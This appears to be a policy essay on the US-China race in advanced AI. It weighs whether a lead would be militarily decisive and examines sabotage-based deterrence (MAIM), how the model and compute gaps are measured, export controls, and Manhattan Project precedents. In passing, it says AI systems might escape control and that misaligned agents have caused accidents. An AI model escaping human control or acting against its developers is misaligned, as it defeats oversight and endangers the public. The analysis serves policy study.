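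Fearon's argument that deterrence would survive is therefore stronger, but the measures that preserve deterrence could themselves be dangerous. Hiding bombs abroad, or building missiles that ignore orders after launch so that nobody can hack them, would increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

### Faster weapons research

A country might also use AI to invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond. Pruet and colleagues calculate that if AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040. The United States is building a class of 12 submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, detection science would be 50 years beyond the level expected when that submarine retires.

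Before an army can fight with a design, however, engineers have to turn it into a product, factories have to make it in large numbers, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Fearon observes that each stage involves thousands of decisions by people with different interests. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

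Aschenbrenner expects robots to do much of the building. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident because robotics has advanced more slowly than other AI. If victory depends on having the most drones, a country with better designs could lose to one with more factories.

Biological weapons need much less industry, and Aschenbrenner fears that AI could design diseases to target particular ethnic groups. Fearon thinks human genetic variety and the complexity of immune systems would make this difficult, though he does not dismiss it. States also have reason to fear retaliation and the infection of their own people. Fearon worries more about individuals and terrorist groups, who are harder to deter. A lead over China would give democracies little protection from them unless governments also controlled who could use dangerous models.

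### Economic growth

Advanced AI could eventually make its owner much richer than its rivals. Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the first will be about eight times larger after ten years. The larger economy could pay for far more drones, ships and interceptors.

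Before nuclear weapons, an eight-to-one economic advantage would probably have decided a major war. According to Fearon, nuclear weapons turned conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side in effect bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. The American economy is already far more than eight times the size of North Korea's, but this has not made North Korea obey.

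Wealth and better weapons would still matter in conflicts that did not threaten a nuclear power's survival. Fearon says that AI-guided targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A lead can therefore affect who wins a regional war without enabling China or the United States to conquer the other.

His argument also weakens the more ambitious versions of the entente strategy. If North Korea can resist American pressure, China could probably resist a coalition with better AI. A lead would then give democracies less power to impose safety rules than Amodei's plan requires, and they would have to offer China terms it preferred.

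### Rivals one step behind

On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view, whether a lead in AI is decisive depends on how far ahead a country is of its rival, not on reaching a particular level of capability. They number successive levels of AI capability and suggest that a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect superintelligence to be decisive often imagine it fighting today's armies rather than a rival whose AI is only slightly worse.

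The follower could keep that distance short by stealing the leader's model or sabotaging its data centres. Security specialists grade protection against theft from 1 to 5, where level 5 can stop the most determined efforts of a powerful state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. A rival that stole the leader's model would nearly match the leader in model capability, though it would still need enough compute to run many copies.

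Sometimes, however, a small disadvantage in planning could be enough to lose. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military plans that look attractive for several moves and then turn out to be traps. If a trap takes eight moves to close, a country whose AI can plan nine moves ahead can set it, and a country whose AI can plan only seven ahead will not see it. But outwitting an opponent in one operation falls far short of disarming a nuclear power.

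The one-step-behind argument is weakest if there is an intelligence explosion, because a short delay would then mean a large difference in technology. Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a seven-month lead equals about six years of ordinary progress. Matching the 20- to 30-year gap between the two sides in the Gulf War would require a lead of two to three years at that pace. For a seven-month lead to produce the same gap, military technology would have to advance at about 34 to 51 times the normal pace.

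Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive rests partly on the hope that the first superintelligences would be so good at hacking and other attacks that their owner would not need a new generation of weapons. Those attacks would face the same obstacles Fearon describes. The leader's advantage would also last only as long as progress stayed rapid. If research slowed down again, a follower seven months behind would reach the same point seven months later, so the leader would have to build and use its new weapons before then.

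Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country can dominate others only if it controls its own AI, and that an intelligence explosion makes that control harder to keep. The conditions most likely to make a short lead decisive are therefore also the most likely to leave no one in control of the AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that expects to lose everything to a rival's lead in AI has a reason to act before that lead becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI, start from this premise. They argue that states would sabotage any rival's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", and that the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from making one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured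 destruction.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, break the reasoning into four steps, with the United States as the leader:

1. The first country to build superintelligence could dominate even rivals with nuclear weapons.
2. China would rather risk war than let the United States dominate it.
3. The United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China.
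4. Therefore, both countries hold back, and neither has to carry out its threats.

The attacks would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, a state could escalate to overt cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting small would give the leader a chance to back down.

Hendrycks has suggested that states should treat thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a red line. He expects an intelligence explosion to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. If developers are as close to automating AI research as their employees warned in 2026, states may need to decide soon whether to accept that red line.

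Nuclear deterrence threatens a country with punishment after it attacks. MAIM mainly threatens to make an AI project fail before it succeeds, so it depends much more on good intelligence and effective sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney identify seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and find that AI sabotage does not clearly meet any of them:

| Condition | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage of AI projects |
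|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack | AI improves in small steps |
| Visible violations | A country can see missiles coming | Developers could hide or spread out their computing |
| A known culprit | The victim knows who launched | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| The means to respond survive | Very likely | Unknown |
| The response works | Very likely | Developers could rebuild or move elsewhere |
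| Little risk of losing control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems might escape control |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Wildeford and Delaney credit some of these points to an earlier RAND commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They also doubt that China would carry out its threats. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so even sabotage without missiles could start a nuclear war.

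Another problem is that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it, as Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). Developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier copy. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. A country that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might accept a delay of several months. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten much broader attacks, which would be more likely to lead to war.

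Abecassis also finds a circular argument in the plan for monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections. But without inspections, a state might not know when to carry out its threat, so the threat might not be credible enough to win inspections.

Even if MAIM worked at first, it might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers train dangerous systems without large data centres, leaving rivals with no obvious target. Better cyber defence could also rule out the milder forms of sabotage, forcing states to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. Still, they think a temporary halt could be valuable if researchers used it to improve alignment.

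*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a response to these criticisms, argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. It presents stabilising measures as a way to turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. A reader who defended MAIM in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggested that countries could agree to keep their compute in a few large sites, or avoid protecting those sites too well, so that each could still stop the other.

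The critics make a good case that MAIM would be much less stable than nuclear deterrence, but they argue less convincingly that a frightened country would not try sabotage. An attack that delayed the leader by only six months could seem worthwhile to a country that hoped to catch up in that time, even if the threat of sabotage had deterred no one.

### When a rival would attack first

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote that RAND commentary, examines preventive attacks on AI projects in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the AI race would cause a war only if leaders first acquired a motive to use force and then decided that force would serve their aims despite the risks. According to the title of an earlier article, which Mueller wrote with Zachary Burdette and two other analysts in July 2025, AI could cause the next big war in six ways but "probably won't".

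Mueller puts more weight on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Chinese leaders who wrongly thought that American AI was about to make their nuclear weapons useless might attack even if Fearon is right. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets a high bar for justifying an attack: China would have to expect an American superintelligence to end Communist Party rule or China's status as a great power.

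Such beliefs could make an attack look worthwhile to China even if American AI itself did not change, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China rates American domination as a loss of 100, expects to lose 20 through retaliation if it attacks American data centres, and thinks an attack would halve the chance of domination. If it puts that chance at 10 percent, an attack reduces its expected loss from domination by 5, which is less than the 20 it would lose through retaliation. If it puts the chance at 80 percent, an attack reduces that expected loss by 40, so attacking looks better than waiting.

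Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing gradual and abrupt progress. A country that is behind loses little by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, because it has time to adapt. If it expects a sudden jump, waiting could be worse than attacking.

Mueller describes three ways the leader can prevent an attack. It can protect or hide its projects so that an attack seems likely to fail. It can threaten retaliation, although this works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to blame. Or it can reassure its rival by being open about its work or sharing technology. These methods can conflict. Hiding a data centre makes it harder to bomb but also prevents the rival from seeing that the project is harmless.

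Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether slowing down would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when nobody knows how close a rival is, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage answers that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument is a problem for people who want to use a lead to slow down and work on safety, since a long pause would also prolong the uncertainty. But she wants openness as well as speed, and countries can share information about their projects without racing.

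### The size of lead that helps safety

A lead can provide time for safety work without being decisive. If AI improves steadily and China's nuclear deterrent is secure, the United States could be a year ahead without threatening China's survival. American developers could then use several months of that lead for testing and alignment, and China would have little reason to risk war over the rest.

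During an intelligence explosion, a one-year lead could look to a rival like the start of permanent domination. Yet Aschenbrenner would have the leader pause at this point, when its data centres held its most powerful systems and its rival had the strongest reason to steal or destroy them. Katzke and Futerman's warning that a long lead could provoke an attack is most serious in this situation.

Pausing could calm a rival because it lets the gap narrow, but only if the rival can see that the leader has paused. Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI will make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost no outward sign. If it can, satellite pictures will not show whether a company is studying how to control its model or using it to design weapons. The leader would then need to admit inspectors or find some other way to prove what it was doing. Delaney, in *Will competition over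 advanced AI lead to war?*, suggests building systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others. Foreign governments would still need a way to check that the systems would refuse.

In a commentary on the AI race, LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence matters more to the outcome than AGI does. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world, but if AI undermines it, everyone is in danger, whoever wins. Democracies can use part of their lead to work on safety with less risk if deterrence holds, because falling behind for a time would not mean conquest. If it fails, a longer lead could increase the risk of nuclear war before it improved safety.

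## Measurements of the lead and of what sustains it

In late 2026, most estimates put the United States' lead over China in model capability at six to nine months. Jake Sullivan, formerly President Biden's national security adviser, said in October that it was about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November the writer Dan Wang estimated six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and put the American lead in compute at about seven to one. China is therefore much further behind in compute than in models. Whether the American lead in models can grow depends largely on why that is and whether it will last.

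### From test scores to months

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. It reports that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The lag varies partly because companies release models only every few months. In July 2025 Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.3. The American models with the closest scores were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released at the end of March with about 144.6, and OpenAI's o3, released in mid-April with about 147. The Chinese lag was therefore between three and four months. Later that year Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all released new models, but none scored noticeably higher. When DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December, it scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight months earlier,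 so the lag had doubled in about four months.

scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring China's lag from the nearest American model will overestimate or underestimate it. The alternative is to fit smooth curves to each country's scores and measure the distance between them. According to Epoch AI, the frontier rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 8.7 points ahead of Alibaba's best model, or about seven and a half months at that rate. But the uncertainty in the score of Alibaba's July Qwen model alone spans 6.5 points, or more than five months of progress, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

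A month of lead may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points in score. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months rather than four, so the frontier seems to have been moving faster in 2026.

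CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical method that jointly estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 200 points better solves it three times out of four. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* used this method and found that the model was about eight months behind in April 2026. Two months later, CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind. China may have been catching up, or the two Chinese companies may have released their models at different points in the American release cycle.

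Other reports describe a much faster narrowing. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 10 to 15 percent over the year to spring 2026, then 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Chow wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 2026). His newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a model.

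Chris McGuire, a researcher interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and said Moonshot claimed it was comparable to the best American ones. But in government tests of hacking ability by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, it scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A Chinese model can therefore be weeks behind in one kind of work and much further behind in another. For an argument about safety, the gap in dangerous abilities such as hacking matters more than the average gap.

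### What unreleased models hide

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares only publicly released models, but a developer may have had a better unreleased model for months. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Alibaba's July 2025 model was about three months behind o3 measured from its release, and seven months behind measured from its announcement. OpenAI must also have had o3 for some time before announcing it.

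American companies have continued to hold models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Chinese companies may be doing the same, since Anthropic reports that they seem to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones proprietary. The true lag depends on the difference between the two delays. If American companies typically hold a model four months longer than Chinese companies do, a public lag of seven months corresponds to a true lag of 11. If Chinese companies hold theirs four months longer, the true lag is three months, and a six-month pause would use up more than the lead.

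### Why estimates of compute differ

Estimates of America's advantage in compute differ even more than estimates of its lead in models, mainly because they count different things. The highest commonly cited national figure is 11 to 1, from a study that Anthropic cites, but it applies only if the United States tightens its restrictions. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, puts the present advantage at about 9 to 1.

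| Source | American advantage | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Frequency | About 7 to 1 | Each country's compute capacity |
| Parrack | About 9 to 1 | Each country's AI compute |
| Anthropic | About 11 to 1 | Compute available if the US tightens its controls |
| Anthropic | 25 to 1 in 2026, 50 to 1 in 2027 | Nvidia's yearly output against Huawei's |

The American lead is largest when measured by yearly output, because that measure leaves out the foreign chips in China's stock of compute. Sullivan said China makes about 4 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access raise its "effective share" to nearly 40 percent. If he meant 40 percent of Nvidia's output, the American advantage would be only 2.5 to 1. No other estimate here is that low. By Sullivan's figures, though, the size of the lead depends heavily on the chips China gets from abroad, which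 are also the hardest to count.

Another measure of the lead is where AI computing clusters are located. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. The European Union had less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known large AI clusters. Allied companies help to make the chips, but the data centres that run them are mostly in the United States. A count by location misses the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

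### Giving up part of the lead and regaining it

Parrack uses his estimate to ask whether the United States could afford pacing, which he defines as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He takes it for granted that this would improve safety and considers only the risk of losing the lead. His argument is that America's real advantage is a lead of several years in compute, which it could use to rebuild a lead of a few months in research:

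1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
2. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.
3. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research does not speed up in proportion, however, so the American company works about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI.
4. An American company could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, and afterwards hold or extend what remained with only part of its compute.

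The figure of 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, which makes it possible to work out an example. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead and stops capability research for three months while its Chinese rival continues as before. Its lead falls to four months. How quickly it regains the other three depends on how much of its compute it then puts into capability research:

| Share of compute for capability research | Compute compared with the rival | Research speed compared with the rival | Time to regain three months |
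|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | Equal | Equal | Never |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times | About 7 months |
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | Just over 3 months |

In the middle case, the company regains its lead within a year of stopping and has 43 percent of its compute available for safety and security throughout the recovery. This is much more encouraging than the view that a company can use each month of its lead only once.

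The gap between American and Chinese companies has stayed at around seven months in recent years, which does not fit the calculation. If American companies had worked 1.9 times as fast, Chinese companies would have made about 19 months' worth of American progress in three years and fallen another 17 months behind. Perhaps the compute advantage was smaller in earlier years, or compute will matter more once AI does most of the research, as Parrack expects. Otherwise, Chinese companies must be making up almost half of the progress they need to keep pace in some other way, perhaps by copying American work or using their chips more efficiently than American companies do. Until the United States knows which explanation is right, it cannot count on regaining a lead that it gives up.

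Parrack also argues that a lead in compute would protect the United States even if Chinese models caught up, because it could run nine times as many AI workers as China. He says that if China put half its compute into research and American labs matched this, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for deployment as China. That is correct if only one lab matches the Chinese effort, which leaves the United States with 8.5 times China's total compute and China with 0.5. If four American labs each matched it, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

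### Three ways the plan could fail

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States cannot. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a single Chinese project with all of China's compute would have more than any American company with less than a ninth of America's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, which puts it well above that threshold, but Google needs much of this compute to serve customers.

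*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that such concentration matters more than national totals. It says China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which use around 100,000, and perhaps to keep up as these grow to between 300,000 and 500,000. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that China can supply a few priority projects, but that its smaller total limits how many companies can compete and how widely they can deploy their models. Pooling would therefore weaken Parrack's argument about research speed more than his argument about deployment. It would also leave Chinese companies with little compute for anything else.

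The next objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly, which would do more damage. In the example above, if the Chinese company doubled its compute, the American one would be only 1.3 times as fast at full effort and would need about nine months to regain its three months. If the Chinese company tripled its compute, that would take about three years. The plan therefore depends on the controls, and a government would need to know that they were working before it approved a long slowdown.

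The last objection is that the United States might misjudge its lead and let China pull ahead. A country with more compute can normally catch up, but the figure of 1.9 applies when both sides have equally good AI. If China's better models made its research more than 1.9 times as productive per unit of compute, America's extra chips would no longer be enough for it to catch up. Such a difference seems unlikely after a small miscalculation, but more plausible during an intelligence explosion. The United States might not notice its mistake in time because some models are unreleased.

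Parrack is more persuasive about short delays. He points out that accidents with misaligned agents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall. A company that avoided one such setback could make up much of the time it lost by slowing down.

### How Chinese developers keep up

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models to speed up research. If the American part is large, a US slowdown would also slow China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise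 argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. The effect would be delayed, because a company seven months behind could keep learning from existing American models until it had nearly caught up.

tilmanr and Schaeffer would tackle distillation first, because it may matter a great deal and looks relatively easy to reduce. Anthropic, which loses business to copied models and so has reason to emphasise the copying, describes Chinese labs creating thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models. A former researcher at the Chinese company ByteDance called distillation a shortcut that saves labs from building their own systems for producing training data. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese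 companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit the companies with greater efficiency. Nobody has measured how much of the catch-up comes from distillation and how much from efficiency.

Smuggling brings chips into China. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. Investigators have also examined whether chips from Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers, ended up in China, which the company denies, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). Croucher concludes that America should speed up, but if Chinese companies get their chips and methods from America, speeding up gives them more to take.

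Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without breaking American law, which controls the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. Congress could close this route by passing the Remote Access Security Act, one of several bills that American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes. Another, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to verify that chips stay where they are supposed to be.

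Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would affect the lead most suddenly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while labs remain exposed to such theft, and sees this as another reason for pacing, which would give them time to improve their security.

Published methods are less clearly a cause of catch-up, because leaders can use them too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, a better method narrows the gap only if it helps labs with little compute much more than labs with a lot. If it makes everyone's chips twice as effective, a company with ten times as many chips still has ten times the effective compute. However, a follower doesn't have to pay to discover the method, which can be expensive.

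American open-weight models have probably helped Chinese labs less. The one OpenAI released in August 2025 scored 139.6 on Epoch AI's index, below the 145.3 of the Qwen model Alibaba had released the month before. Chinese labs could still learn from the design of OpenAI's model.

### What could lengthen the lead

More chips would help if America's supply grows faster than China's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that the main obstacle for democracies is the time needed to get a data centre running. In their financial model, each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. Large projects take about 24 months in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten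 countries they compare, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

China is not one of the ten, so these results show where Western companies are likely to build, but not whether democracies are staying ahead of Beijing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want a shift in relative progress towards democracies rather than a general acceleration. Yet their main domestic proposals, such as faster permits and grid connections, would speed up construction in democracies without slowing it in China. The result would be a general acceleration unless democracies used the extra compute for something other than reaching the frontier sooner.

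AI that does AI research could turn a lead in compute into a lead in models. Anthropic expects the advantage of having more chips to compound as models help to build their successors. If research speed rose in full proportion to compute, Parrack's 3.5-fold edge would make an American company 3.5 times as fast, up from 1.9. But Anthropic says that Chinese labs use American models in their research too. American companies would have to restrict who can use their best models to keep the benefit to themselves, and they would lose customers by doing so.

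### Whether export controls work

Supporters and critics of export controls agree that China is short of advanced chips but disagree about the effects of the shortage. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese labs name lack of compute as a main constraint and blame the controls for it. One said the effect of supplying American chips would be "huge, really huge". David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says the controls are making China's best AI chips fall further behind America's.

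Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. Writers in Lawfare also reject as a fallacy the idea that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. A common objection to export controls is that shortages force Chinese companies to become more efficient and push China to build its own chip industry.

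The timing supports Anthropic's argument on self-sufficiency, since Beijing began Made in China 2025 and its national chip investment fund years before the controls. The controls may still have added to the demand for Chinese chips by removing the competition. As evidence that China's effort is failing, Anthropic says Huawei's output will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027. But China's industry could be growing even as it falls further behind Nvidia. If Huawei increased its output by half while Nvidia tripled its own, Huawei's share would still drop from 4 percent to 2 percent.

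The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls restrict them. They would have little reason to buy smuggled servers or train their main models in Southeast Asia if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful. The critics have a stronger case on efficiency, because Chinese models have stayed close with much less compute. But American companies can adopt any efficient method that Chinese companies publish and run it on more chips. So far, the controls seem to have limited China's compute without producing a growing lead in models.

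Export controls on chips may have more effect as training frontier models requires more chips. RAND notes that developers used two chips to train a leading model in 2012 and clusters of hundreds of thousands in 2025, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to need millions by 2030 if the trend continues. China can gather 100,000 chips for one project despite the controls, but gathering several million would be much harder.

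### Whether 12 to 24 months is attainable

To see what Anthropic's target would require, suppose the lead is seven months in December 2026 and an American company releases a new model 18 months later. To match it, Chinese companies must make as much progress as American companies make in 25 months. If they advance at the American pace, they will match it seven months after its release. For the delay to be 12 months, they would have to advance at 83 percent of the American pace from December 2026 on, and for it to be 24 months, at 60 percent.

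By Parrack's figures, a Chinese company that relied only on its smaller supply of compute would manage about 53 percent, so the whole range is possible in principle. To reach a 12-month lead, the United States would have to remove about a third of what now lets Chinese companies keep up. A 24-month lead would require removing about 85 percent. Removing a third looks achievable if Congress closes the remote-access loophole and companies make distillation much harder, but removing 85 percent does not, because some of the catch-up comes from Chinese engineering that American law cannot stop.

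These figures also assume that American companies never slow down. If they stopped capability research for six of those 18 months, they would keep a 12-month lead only if Chinese companies advanced at no more than 63 percent of the normal American pace. Keeping a 24-month lead would require a Chinese pace of no more than 45 percent, which is slower than Parrack's figures imply even for a company with no outside help. A pause would also give Chinese companies less to copy, which would offset some of the lost lead. Even so, the United States could plausibly have a lead of about a year by 2028, or a shorter one after a substantial pause, but probably not both a two-year lead and a pause.

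How long such a lead could last depends first on chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028 because it lacks ASML's most advanced machines, but that China could make significant numbers of chips if the United States continues to enforce its restrictions poorly. A lead in compute could therefore last until around the end of the decade. A lead in models is less secure because a single theft could end it.

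## What states did with earlier technological leads

If the United States gained a lead of a year or more in AI, it would again be well ahead of its rivals in a dangerous technology. It built the first atomic bomb, and for four years it was the only country that had any. Later it tried to make nuclear energy safer by sharing it, helped a rival keep its weapons under control, and gave up biological weapons.

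### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

The scientists who first urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get one first. Some American officials feared a German lead of about two years, according to the Nuclear Museum. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German scientists knew what American scientists knew and had acted on it. They did know, but around that time they decided that a bomb would take too much effort and continued only a small research programme.

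The United States therefore had a very large lead, but its leaders were slow to realise it. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no real progress, about a year and a half before the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not treat this as final while definite reasons for doubt remained. By June 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was telling members of Congress about the race with Germany in the past tense. That November, Allied scientists searching captured laboratories found papers in Strasbourg. Their leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called these "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no bomb, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. According to Wellerstein, Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until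 Germany fell.

The project did not slow down. It tested a bomb in July 1945, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan. Only one scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the Los Alamos laboratory once it was clear that Germany was out of the race. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others who had joined because of Germany stayed. The most common reason was that they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He also remembers Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

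The Allies could have used their lead time on the atomic bomb for diplomacy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, report that Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but that the meeting mainly made the president wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. The Soviet Union learned of the project through spies instead, and sped up its own after Hiroshima.

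This case is evidence against the assumption that developers will slow down once their lead allows it. Fear of Germany started the project, but by the time that fear had gone, the people involved had other reasons to finish it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the United States was still fighting Japan and had an immediate use for the bomb. AI companies are not at war, although they have investors and customers waiting for better models. Groves's argument would also be easy to repeat today, because Chinese labs may have strong unreleased models. A company that refused to slow down until it was certain of its lead might therefore never slow down.

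### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The American nuclear monopoly lasted just over four years, from July 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. That is about twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes for in AI. For much of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. In January 1946, military planners assumed they could use 196, but the country had about seven. The stockpile was kept so secret that President Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how small it was.

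Even so, the government tried seriously to work out how the world could control the technology. In March 1946 a State Department committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and other experts, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Under the plan, a United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous atomic work. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the system collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs at the end of the process.

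Truman then appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan to the United Nations. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and made changes that favoured the United States. Within days, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko responded with his country's own plan.

| Plan | When the United States gives up its bombs | What the Soviet Union must do | Punishment for cheating |
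|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal | In the last stage | Reveal and hand over its facilities in stages | Relies mainly on openness and cooperation |
| Baruch | In the last stage | Allow a survey of its resources first | Swift, with no veto in the Security Council |
| Gromyko | Within three months | Promise not to make bombs | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

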